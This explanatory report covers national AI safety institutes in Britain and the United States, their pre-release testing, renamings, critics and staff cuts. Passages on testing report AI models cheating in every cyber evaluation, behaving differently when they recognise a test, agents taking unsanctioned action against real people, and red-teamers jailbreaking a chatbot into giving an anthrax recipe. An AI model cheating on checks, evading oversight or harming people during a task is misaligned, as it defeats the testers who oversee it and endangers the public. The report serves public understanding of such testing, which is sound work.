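# Proposals to wind down national AI safety institutes, and the arguments for and against them

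## What AI safety institutes do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks and advises officials on them, usually without any power to regulate. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and other countries have followed. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and try to test them before public release. Libertarian writers, technology investors and some officials have argued that governments should close the institutes, cut them back, or keep them but give them no power. Much of that dispute concerns practical details, such as the terms on which a company hands over a model and what happens to the results.

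### Why governments set them up

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of three leading AI developers at Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. Most governments lacked the technical staff to check these claims and relied on the companies to police themselves. Sunak thought this was untenable ("Companies can't be left to mark their own homework"), and in November 2023 he announced a British AI safety institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

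The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in the same month. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, created it to help carry out President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute worked with more than 200 universities, companies and other partners on ways to measure AI risk.

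The UK institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US center became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### How the two differ

The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger than the US center. It lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The US center gets $10 million, about an eighth as much according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026).

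They also sit in different parts of government. The British institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the center of British government, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out. The US center is still formally part of NIST, an agency that mostly writes voluntary standards, but it has also moved closer to the White House. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A month later two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Britain published its reorganization, but the American changes have become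 known mainly through unnamed officials, which is part of why they worry people who want the center's findings kept separate from politics.

The UK's AI Security Institute presents itself as a research organization. Besides testing models, it studies how chatbots persuade people, funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, and gives away much of its software, including Inspect, a testing toolkit that several other national institutes also use. Its main public document, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first appeared in December 2025 and draws on two years of work with more than 30 frontier systems. The report gives decision-makers data but makes no policy recommendations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

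The US center has a more commercial and national mandate than the UK institute. NIST's web page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. The center also assesses foreign models, chiefly Chinese ones, for their capabilities and for hidden weaknesses such as backdoors. It is responsible for representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, and the UK institute lists no similar task.

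### How a pre-deployment test runs

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. It starts with an agreement between the developer and the institute. The developer has no legal duty to sign one, so the arrangement is called voluntary access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that cover tests before release, further tests afterwards and joint research. NIST had renegotiated older partnerships to fit the Trump administration's instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI also work with CAISI, which brings the number of companies to five, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (August 2026). The UK institute makes its own agreements and announced one with Microsoft on the same day as NIST.

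Next, the developer gives the testers access to the model. Developers frequently supply the US center with models whose safeguards they have weakened or removed, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain how to make one. Testers need these versions to measure what a model can do, and the protected version to measure how well its refusals hold. Specialists from other agencies can join the testing, and the American agreements allow for work in classified settings.

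It is less clear how far this access extends beyond the models themselves. The UK institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times found that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. These could both be true if companies discuss their safety methods but don't disclose how they train their models. Either way, the testers learn about a model mostly by observing its behavior.

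To test for cyber misuse, the UK's AI Security Institute uses short puzzles, in which a model must exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text, and simulations of whole networks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Testers record how far the model gets and how fast. Standard tests cap the computing power the model can use, and the institute has found that raising the cap changes the measured ability. A poor score under a tight cap is therefore weak evidence about what a patient attacker could do with the same model.

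For biological and chemical misuse, institutes measure how much a model adds to what a person could manage without it, which is called uplift. NIST has published draft guidance on measuring this. Institutes also test whether a model's safeguards hold. The New York Times reporter watched four members of the UK institute's red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weak points, ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. Such teams also look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets around a model's safety rules in general, and the hours they need to find one are a rough measure of how strong the protections are.

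Loss of control is the hardest of these risks to test for. It would occur if an AI system acted against the wishes of the people running it and they could not readily stop it. The UK institute breaks this risk down into abilities and tendencies that it can measure separately. It has built tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers or break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which testers run it. In other tests, the institute gives a model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by sabotaging safety research, and observes whether the model does so.

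Scores alone can mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and models also cheat. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore read the transcripts of what the model did. The tests also carry some risk. Later in 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, and it then tightened its security.

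The US center's mandate lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to focus on. It does not list loss of control, which is formally a British specialty, but the center has touched on the subject by publishing on cheating by AI agents. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the center and two other agencies prioritize research on keeping AI systems under human control.

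After testing, the institute shares its findings with the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the UK red team, told the New York Times that the companies try to fix the problem and then report back. NIST likewise refers to "voluntary product improvements". Institutes also share findings within government. In Britain, the findings go to the National Cyber Security Centre and defense scientists. In the United States, the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives the center regular feedback on its evaluations.

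The institutes publish only part of their work. In late 2024, the UK institute and the US center published joint reports on pre-release versions of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In April 2026, the UK institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. But the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. The US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. It has continued to issue guidance since then, including advice on how to prepare for incidents while training and testing models. That guidance contains little information about any particular model, so outsiders know roughly how many evaluations the center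 has done but can't easily judge how useful they were.

### What the institutes cannot do

Neither institute can demand access to a model or block its release. If testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and warn their own government, but the developer decides what to do. In October 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that companies that cannot control the risks of a system should "not release the system". This was an appeal, which the institute cannot turn into an order. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that giving the institute the power to compel access would require legislation.

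Voluntary access to models depends on the consent of the developer and the tolerance of its home government. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had examined them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure US systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Access was restored after 17 days, and on October 12 the minister, Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said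 that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported.

The US center does not have that second problem, but it has no more legal power than its British counterpart. Biden's executive order had required developers to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, but President Donald Trump repealed it within hours of taking office in January 2025. The White House finalized a new framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. That framework is also voluntary and was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

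Other parts of the US government have ways to stop a model from spreading. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily placed export restrictions on Anthropic, using trade powers that the department's testing center does not have.

### The changes of name

The British government was the first to drop the word "safety", in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that the new name better described what the team had always done, and that its work did not center on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". The change signaled a turn toward national security and crime, and a new team was set up to study criminal misuse, but it did not signal that ministers had lost interest in loss of control. Kyle warned in the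 same statement that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and the institute still researches both.

The American renaming of June 2025 was more openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signalled deregulation when he announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although the institute had never had the power to regulate. Lutnick kept its testing of models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. NIST's partner group of companies and universities, the AI Safety Consortium, also dropped "Safety" from its name in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

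On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so CAISI became CAISSI. Its tasks remained essentially those that Lutnick had given it the year before. For now the two terms mean the same thing in law, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order justified the new term by citing the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The name can confuse newcomers because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that outdoes humans at every mental task, while the center tests the models that companies are building now.

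### Similar bodies elsewhere

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organizations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Britain helped set up several of them. Some work with the British and American bodies through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has also dropped the phrase "AI safety institutes" from its name. The network's members compare testing methods and publish the practices they agree on. They last met to do this in Seoul in July 2026.

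## What the critics want and why

Very few critics of these institutes have asked a government to abolish one. Most want to narrow an institute's job, usually to writing standards for measuring AI, or to let it keep testing models without ever gaining the power to delay a release. These demands are easy to confuse with calls for abolition, because an attack on "AI safety" as a cause can sound like a call to close an institute that used to have those words in its name.

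### Closure

Paul Winfree came closest to asking for closure. He worked on budgets and domestic policy in the first Trump White House and later headed the Economic Policy Innovation Center, a think tank. In *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, published in National Review in October 2024, he argued that the US AI Safety Institute was unlawful because Congress had neither created it nor voted money for it. A week earlier, AI companies had asked Congress to write the institute's existence and duties into law. Winfree urged Congress to refuse and accused the companies of trying to choose their own regulator.

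He did not ask anyone to shut the institute, though it is hard to see what else a government should do with an agency it believes is unlawful. His request would have left the institute as it was, based on executive authority alone. That basis proved more secure than it looked, since Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order did not abolish the institute (Fortune, 2025).

No call for closure has come to light from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market group that campaigns against regulation. In October 2025, CEI sent the White House science office its views on what was holding American AI back. It concentrated on antitrust policy and urged Congress to adopt one federal framework, because the states had about 1,000 AI bills enacted or pending (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2025). Five months later, it answered a NIST request for advice on the security of AI agents, and began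 by approving of how NIST had described AI safety and AI security (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026). By responding in this way, CEI was trying to influence the agency's work. No call for closure has come to light from the Mercatus Center, the R Street Institute or the Abundance Institute either, three other market-minded groups that write about AI.

British free-marketeers have been milder still. In *AI overregulation risks human progress* (2023), Matthew Lesh of the Institute of Economic Affairs responded to Sunak's October 2023 speech on AI safety by warning against "fear mongering", but he also said that safety measures "will be necessary to tackle specific problems as they arise". In a proposal published by the Adam Smith Institute, Axiotes and Bolland (2023) called for mandatory outside audits of the largest and riskiest training runs, with the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team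 that became the UK institute, in charge of monitoring. That goes well beyond anything the institute can do today. Air Street Capital, a London venture investor, described the institute as "genuinely world-leading" in Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts* (January 2025).

Air Street gave this praise even though it thought the dangers were overblown. It called biological risk from AI "more hypothetical than real" and judged AI agents too brittle for the most sophisticated misuse. That view of agents is now outdated, since the UK institute's own test agents acted against real people and organizations in 2026. But Air Street's position was coherent, because someone who doubts that a risk is large can still want a competent office to check.

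The US institute came closest to closing during a general drive to cut federal staff, which had little to do with any of these writers. In January 2025 the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing newly hired staff, who are easier to fire, and almost everyone at the institute was newly hired. Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center, described the episode in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The following month, after reports that NIST would lose as many as 500 people, Fortune judged the institute "effectively done for", but it survived both threats.

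### A narrower task

The most senior advocate of a narrower job is Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In July 2025 he told a technology industry audience that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for safety tests. He said of its tests for existential risk, meaning threats to humanity as a whole, "I think we kind of lost our way there". FedScoop's *Kratsios* (2025) reports that he wanted NIST to go "back to basics" by publishing the best possible standards and doing metrology, the science of measurement. Companies could then run whatever evaluations they liked, and each industry could work out what makes a good test for its own uses.

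"Hijacked" is a strong word for what happened, since the institute was a small office within NIST, which had roughly 3,400 employees. The remark also didn't match the administration's own policy. The day before Kratsios spoke, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave the center a part in building national security evaluations.

Leaving the tests to industry and the standards to NIST also poses a practical problem, because people have mostly learned what makes an AI test good or bad by running tests. The UK institute, for example, discovered cheating in its cyber evaluations because it ran them. A standards office with no access to frontier models would have to learn such things from the companies its standards apply to. That could work, since companies do publish some of their methods, but the office would have little way of knowing what they had left out.

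Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute shares the worry about NIST but draws a different conclusion. Governments and companies around the world use NIST's standards partly because they regard the agency as neutral, and a politicized AI institute could damage that reputation. Yet McBride wrote in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST Integrity* that the institute had a role to play and that NIST was probably a good place for it. He objected to the politics around the testing, which ending the tests would not necessarily fix.

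The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), wants the British institute to focus on helping people use AI. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, Ayesha Bhatti, the center's head of digital policy for Britain and the EU, said they should have made it an "AI Solutions Institute", a hub for best practice in using AI. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Bhatti argued that China, France and the United States now cared more about adopting AI quickly, so an institute devoted to extreme risks had limited relevance. That was a fair reading of the mood just after that month's Paris summit, but it has dated, because by August 2026 the White House had its own framework for testing frontier models.

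The same think tank's proposal for the United States was closer to the existing work. The Center for Data Innovation (2025) wanted the American institute to develop ways of evaluating models after release, set up national databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and give away testing tools. Testing after release suits a product that its maker can patch or withdraw, but it works badly for open-weight models because anyone can download and keep a copy that the maker cannot recall.

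### Testing without power over releases

The largest group of critics would let the institutes go on testing, as long as nobody needs their approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that the US center already evaluates leading models before release without any power to demand them, and concludes that the administration "does not need coercive authority to accomplish its goals". It fears that a rule about cyber weapons would, over several administrations, become a rule about what models may say. Writers at the Cato Institute and the American Enterprise Institute have also argued against government vetting. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner defends the center as an "early alert system" whose voluntary tests give the public some independent check on what companies say about safety.

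Ball made the fullest case for this position in early 2025. He had long criticized the Biden administration's approach to AI safety, which in his view lumped bias and misinformation together with catastrophic risks until the term meant almost anything. But he wanted to keep the institute and raise its budget. He thought measuring threats such as engineered pathogens and large cyberattacks was "obviously a government function", and that the institute already had the staff and the agreements with developers to do it. Closing it, he argued, would only force the government to rebuild it. Because the institute could not regulate, most of his usual worries about a powerful agency did not apply.

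Ball also criticized people who dismissed these risks as science fiction. OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic had warned that its next model might need stronger safeguards. Ball wrote that anyone who called the danger imaginary was implying that both companies were wrong or lying, and ought to explain why. This is a good reply to a lazy dismissal, but the companies' warnings were forecasts from tests they had designed themselves, which seems a further reason to want an outside tester.

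Ball's longer-term plan for the institute overlaps with what Kratsios and Bhatti wanted. In his example, a hospital's technology chief is choosing an AI system to update health records, and state rules require the hospital to use AI responsibly and write a report about it, without defining responsible use. The institute could publish free tools for testing AI on practical tasks like this, so that buyers knew what they were getting and regulators could write rules with measurable requirements. He did not expect it to build a test for every industry, and thought private evaluators would do much of that work. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads*, Ball soon joined the White House science office, where Kratsios was his director.

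Some critics think a statute is the way to limit the center. Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, wrote in a January 2026 letter to the House Science Committee that federal capacity to evaluate AI was growing faster than the rules around it. Evaluations start as research, but officials may begin to attach consequences to the results, and a technical program can drift into enforcement without anyone deciding that it should. Nabil asked Congress to define the purpose of the evaluations, separate research and assessment from enforcement, and create a way to correct mistakes. He said this would strengthen the government's capacity to evaluate AI. Winfree and Nabil both objected that the center had no proper basis in law, but they asked Congress for opposite things.

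A federal bill known as GAAIA would give the center a statutory basis, but all its provisions on the center would expire after three years. According to the Cato Institute, the bill would have the center represent the United States in international negotiations on AI standards and brief Congress on companies' reports of catastrophic risks. The center would also have to tell Congress where it lacks the legal authority to do its job. People who want the center to stay weak might scrutinize that last duty, since the center could use it to ask for more power.

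A purely advisory body is weak because everyone can ignore it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in 2026 that the center was still testing frontier models and had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but that nobody in government or at the AI companies was legally required to listen to it. The James Madison Institute approves of this arrangement, but it troubles people who take the risks more seriously.

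### The libertarian premises

Libertarian writers start from permissionless innovation, the idea that people should be free to build and sell new things without asking permission, and that the law should deal with harms when they appear. Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. In testimony to Congress in March 2024, Thierer (2024) credited it with America's success in digital technology. He said the country let new technologies be "born free" and handled problems later through flexible rules and talks among everyone affected. The harm done by requiring permission in advance is hard to see, because nobody can count the products that people never built.

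Libertarians also doubt that officials can know enough to decide in advance. They cite the knowledge problem, which the economist Friedrich Hayek described in the 1940s. He argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that no central office can collect it. With a new technology, much of that knowledge does not exist yet, because nobody has found out how people will use it.

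James Broughel, an economist at CEI, applied this to AI in 2023 in *Rules for Robots*. The paper warned against "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, in which officials impose a solution before they understand the problem or have established that there is one. Broughel added that government tends to fall behind a fast-moving technology, which writers on regulation call the pacing problem. While the risks remain unclear, he would lean on "regulation by markets", because companies have strong reasons to fix faults that could lose them money or damage their reputation, and they can act faster than an agency. He cited OpenAI's promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on Superalignment, a research project meant to keep very capable AI under human control. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, which weakens his case.

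These arguments are strong objections to detailed rules written years ahead, but much weaker objections to testing. Broughel himself wrote that existential risks deserve careful evaluation, and priority "when the danger is shown to be of sufficient magnitude". Someone has to do the work of showing that. A tester can check whether an existing model can break into a network by trying it, without predicting the future of the technology.

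A libertarian could answer that officials still choose which dangers to look for, and that what a model can do in a laboratory is a poor guide to what people will do with it. Ball concedes some of this, noting that technology spreads slowly and that bioterrorism is surprisingly rare. But these objections support better tests and modest claims about their results, rather than closing the institute that does the testing.

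The premise that bears most directly on the institutes is distrust of discretion, an official's freedom to decide case by case. An official who can refuse a product can ask for favors in return for approving it. The official also has reason to be too cautious, since the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely for a delay. In *The UK risks leading the world in overregulating tech*, Mark Littlewood expected Britain to begin with balanced rules and then "apply a ratchet effect to become ever more risk-averse".

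Neither institute can block a product today, so the premise supports the demand that they never gain that power. It supports closing them only if advisory bodies tend to gain the power to block products, which would have to be shown with evidence from history and law.

### The investors' premises

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, has argued the investors' case most persistently. It speaks for start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech", and wants American policy to favor speed and competition. In March 2025, it presented this to the White House as a "competitiveness agenda" that would keep the country ahead in AI (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025, *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*).

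The argument about start-ups is mostly about fixed costs. A disclosure rule that takes three lawyers a month to comply with is a nuisance to Google but a serious problem for a ten-person company. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published by a16z, quotes Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, as saying that "paperwork favors the powerful". a16z would limit compulsory disclosure to a few basic facts, such as who built a model and when, and would exempt less powerful models.

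This argument is weak as a case against the existing institutes. The five developers that have testing agreements with the US center can all afford lawyers, and a start-up that builds a product on one of their models signs nothing with the center. The burden would become real if Congress made testing compulsory and set the threshold low enough to include smaller developers, so the argument is about the design of a future law.

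Investors and libertarians also argue that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. Thierer told a House subcommittee that American developers risked getting squeezed between European regulation and state laws, especially California's, and that this would make it harder to stay ahead of China. He was criticizing lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento, who have far more power over developers than a voluntary testing office does. Competition with China can also be a reason to keep such an office. Ball wanted the government to have its own experts partly because he expected DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to give away models with dangerous capabilities.

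Surprisingly for a16z, the *Roadmap* also suggests that Congress direct a technical federal office to "identify, test, and benchmark" what AI can do in areas that matter to national security. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and the ability to evade human control. The office would consult independent experts and measure the marginal risk that AI adds. This is very close to the US center's job, though the firm does not name the center. The firm argues that policy should rest on "evidence, not headlines". An investor has reason to like that, since tests that find little danger would weaken the case for regulation.

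The firm is less convincing when it says that AI creates no additional risk in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders both gain from it. Both may gain, but unequally, because a defender has to close every serious hole while an attacker needs to find only one, and many hospitals and small businesses install fixes slowly. The proposed office would have to measure which side gains more.

### Where the critics part, and who pays them

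A leading venture capital firm wants the government to test whether AI can escape human control, while the president's science adviser said that NIST had lost its way with very similar tests. The disagreement doesn't divide business from government in the usual way.

Investors and libertarians also differ over public money. The firm's *Roadmap* calls for federal spending on AI research and for a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would offer start-ups and researchers computing power, data and testing tools. A strict libertarian would object to this more than to a small testing office, because the government would be supplying things that companies could buy for themselves.

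The two groups are closer on state laws, which may help explain why so few of them want the US center gone. Both CEI and a16z want Congress to replace the many state frameworks with one national framework. Nabil warned in his letter that overriding state rules before any federal standards exist would remove obligations without replacing them. Setting federal standards for AI requires federal staff who understand the models, and many of those staff work at the US center.

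All sides have interests of their own. a16z states in its submission to the government, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), that its funds invest in numerous AI developers and that it is a leading investor in start-ups and open-source AI. It stands to lose money if regulation slows those companies. Air Street also invests in the industry, and Air Street Press' *AI fairy unicorn kingdom* openly states the firm's faith in "AI-first companies". CEI says its comments do not represent any donor's views.

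Safety organizations also depend on money, much of it from a few donors who already believe that AI is dangerous. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in AI safety write, said that "this whole place is largely funded by" one of Meta's co-founders and that its conflicts of interest could hardly be greater. The comment, in *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, is one insider's description and can't replace financial accounts. Connor Axiotes, who co-wrote the Adam Smith Institute's call for mandatory audits, was working for Conjecture, a British AI safety company, when it was published. Mandatory audits might well bring such a company customers, just as having very few requirements would help a16z's start-ups.

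## How a testing body is closed, starved or redirected

A government that no longer wants a testing body in its present form has four choices. It can close the office and dismiss its staff (abolition), leave the office open without enough people or money to do its job (starvation), keep the people and money but give them a different task (redirection), or let a more powerful office take over the staff or the work (absorption). Under absorption, the tests may continue, but the other office decides what happens to the results. Since 2024, American officials have threatened or carried out all of these except open abolition, often without making clear which they intended.

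### What each step requires

How hard it is to close, starve or redirect a testing body depends on how it was created. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned in Washington for rules against catastrophic AI risks, pointed out in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that the US institute came from an administrative change inside an agency, so "simple department-level action" could alter or end it. Biden's executive order had given NIST a list of tasks, and the Commerce Department had set up the institute to carry them out. A commerce secretary could therefore close it without asking Congress. Repealing the order would not necessarily close it, although news reports in 2024, such as MeriTalk's, suggested otherwise by tracing the institute to the order.

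| Step | Who can take it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repealing the founding order | The president | A signature, though an office that a department set up may survive it |
| Refusing to authorize the body in law | Congress, or a few determined senators | Enough resistance to keep a bill out of a must-pass package |
| Cutting staff | The department | A dismissal notice, which is easiest to give people in their first year |
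| Cutting money | Congress, in its yearly spending bills | A smaller sum, or the same sum while the work grows |
| Changing the mission | The commerce secretary | An announcement, if no statute fixes the duties |
| Removing the head | The White House or the department | A request to resign |
| Stopping publications | The White House or the department | An instruction, if no statute requires publication |
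| Moving officials elsewhere | The White House and the department | New reporting lines, which can be informal |

A statute makes some of these steps harder, but it offers limited protection. The Pentagon's office for testing new weapons is legally required to post its annual reports online. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink in May 2025, it lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. By August 2026 it had also taken its reports off the public web, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defense official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. Two Democrats in Congress have demanded answers, and the law gives them good grounds for complaint, though it did not prevent the cuts.

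### The failed attempt to authorize the institute

In 2024 Congress came close to codifying the institute, which means writing its existence and duties into statute. That summer the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to authorize it, the Future of AI Innovation Act, by voice vote. Three of the bill's sponsors were Republicans. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored a similar bill that would also have renamed the institute. Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that urged Congress to codify the institute before the end of the year, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*.

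Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, opposed the bill. He said it would write into law an institute "run by White House political officials and members of big tech", and tried to replace the text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar. Axios (2024) reported that no other senator supported his amendment. Todd Young, the bill's leading Republican sponsor, said that nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection" to the policy and that he was happy to rename the institute. He slightly overstated his case, since Cruz had also complained that NIST's guidance on generative AI listed misinformation and "systemic biases" among the risks to manage. Dean Ball made a similar complaint about Biden's approach.

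Cruz lost in committee but still got what he wanted. With the session nearly over, the sponsors hoped to attach their bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and Mike Johnson, the House speaker, had been negotiating a package of AI measures to add to it. Schumer said that Senate Republicans quit the talks after the November election, and the defense bill lawmakers published in December did not include the package, according to Axios (2024). A few Republican hold-outs, including Cruz, had kept several AI measures out. Cruz was about to become the committee's chairman, so he had little reason to compromise.

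The law might not have protected the institute much. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) pointed out that the Senate text told "the Director" to set up the institute without saying which director. More seriously, neither bill provided any money. The institute was running on $10 million that Congress had given it in March 2024, and Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House AI task force, told NOTUS that without more money a bill was "just noise". Authorization would have made it harder for a commerce secretary to close the institute, but Congress could still have let it shrink for lack of money.

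### The repeal and the staff cuts

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", and Trump did so on his first day back in office. The institute survived the repeal, but its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. NIST's director had already left at the start of 2025. The institute's staff were not invited to that February's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

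On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 probationary staff, about 15% of its workforce. Probationary staff are typically in their first year. The list included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, the program that supports domestic chip manufacturing. Most of the AI safety institute's staff were also on probation, and Axios described the institute as "gutted".

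Two advocacy groups protested almost immediately. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, said that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive" (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, Fortune). She thought the institute did basic coordinating work that the whole industry needed to succeed.

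Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, objected mainly to the use of probationary status to choose whom to lay off. The government had only recently begun serious work on AI safety, so most of its experts were recent hires from the private sector, and dismissing new staff would remove the people who understood the subject. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), he called the savings "trivial" and asked senior officials to make exceptions. He also called the institute "the only office protecting us against catastrophe", which was an overstatement because it had no power over releases. But he was right to object to the selection method, because how recently someone was hired doesn't show whether the government needs them.

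On March 3, Commerce dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about a seventh of the number in the reported plan. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same total but described the 42 as people hired under a law meant to bring in scientists, engineers and other specialists, which seems to conflict with Axios's claim. The difference hardly matters for the institute, because both outlets connected those 42 with the chip program. Neither explained where the other 31 worked. The institute may have lost some support staff, but it seems to have kept its testers.

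It is unclear why the plan shrank. A federal court in California had just ruled that the government's personnel office could not order other agencies to dismiss people, and the office had clarified in its guidance that it was not requiring dismissals. That left the decision with Commerce. Howard Lutnick, who had just taken over the department, had praised NIST at his confirmation hearing as "an essential hub of knowledge". The protests may also have helped, although no public evidence connects them to the outcome.

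The administration justified the cuts as a way to make the whole government more efficient and gave no reason specific to the institute. Axios wrote in February that it was not yet clear whether officials were targeting the institute's work or dismissing the people who were easiest to fire. The final list makes the second explanation more likely, because officials spared the AI safety testers and dismissed the people handling chip subsidies.

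### The new mission

Three months later Lutnick issued a press release that renamed the institute and gave it new duties but kept it inside NIST. He could have closed it the same way. He justified the changes by complaining about censorship and regulation.

The old mission, as MeriTalk described it in 2024, covered the science of measuring AI safety, safety tests of models, and guidelines on reducing risks, including ways to authenticate content and detect synthetic media. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) drops authentication and synthetic media, limits the national security tests to "demonstrable risks", and adds several tasks related to foreign competition, such as measuring how advanced rival countries' models are.

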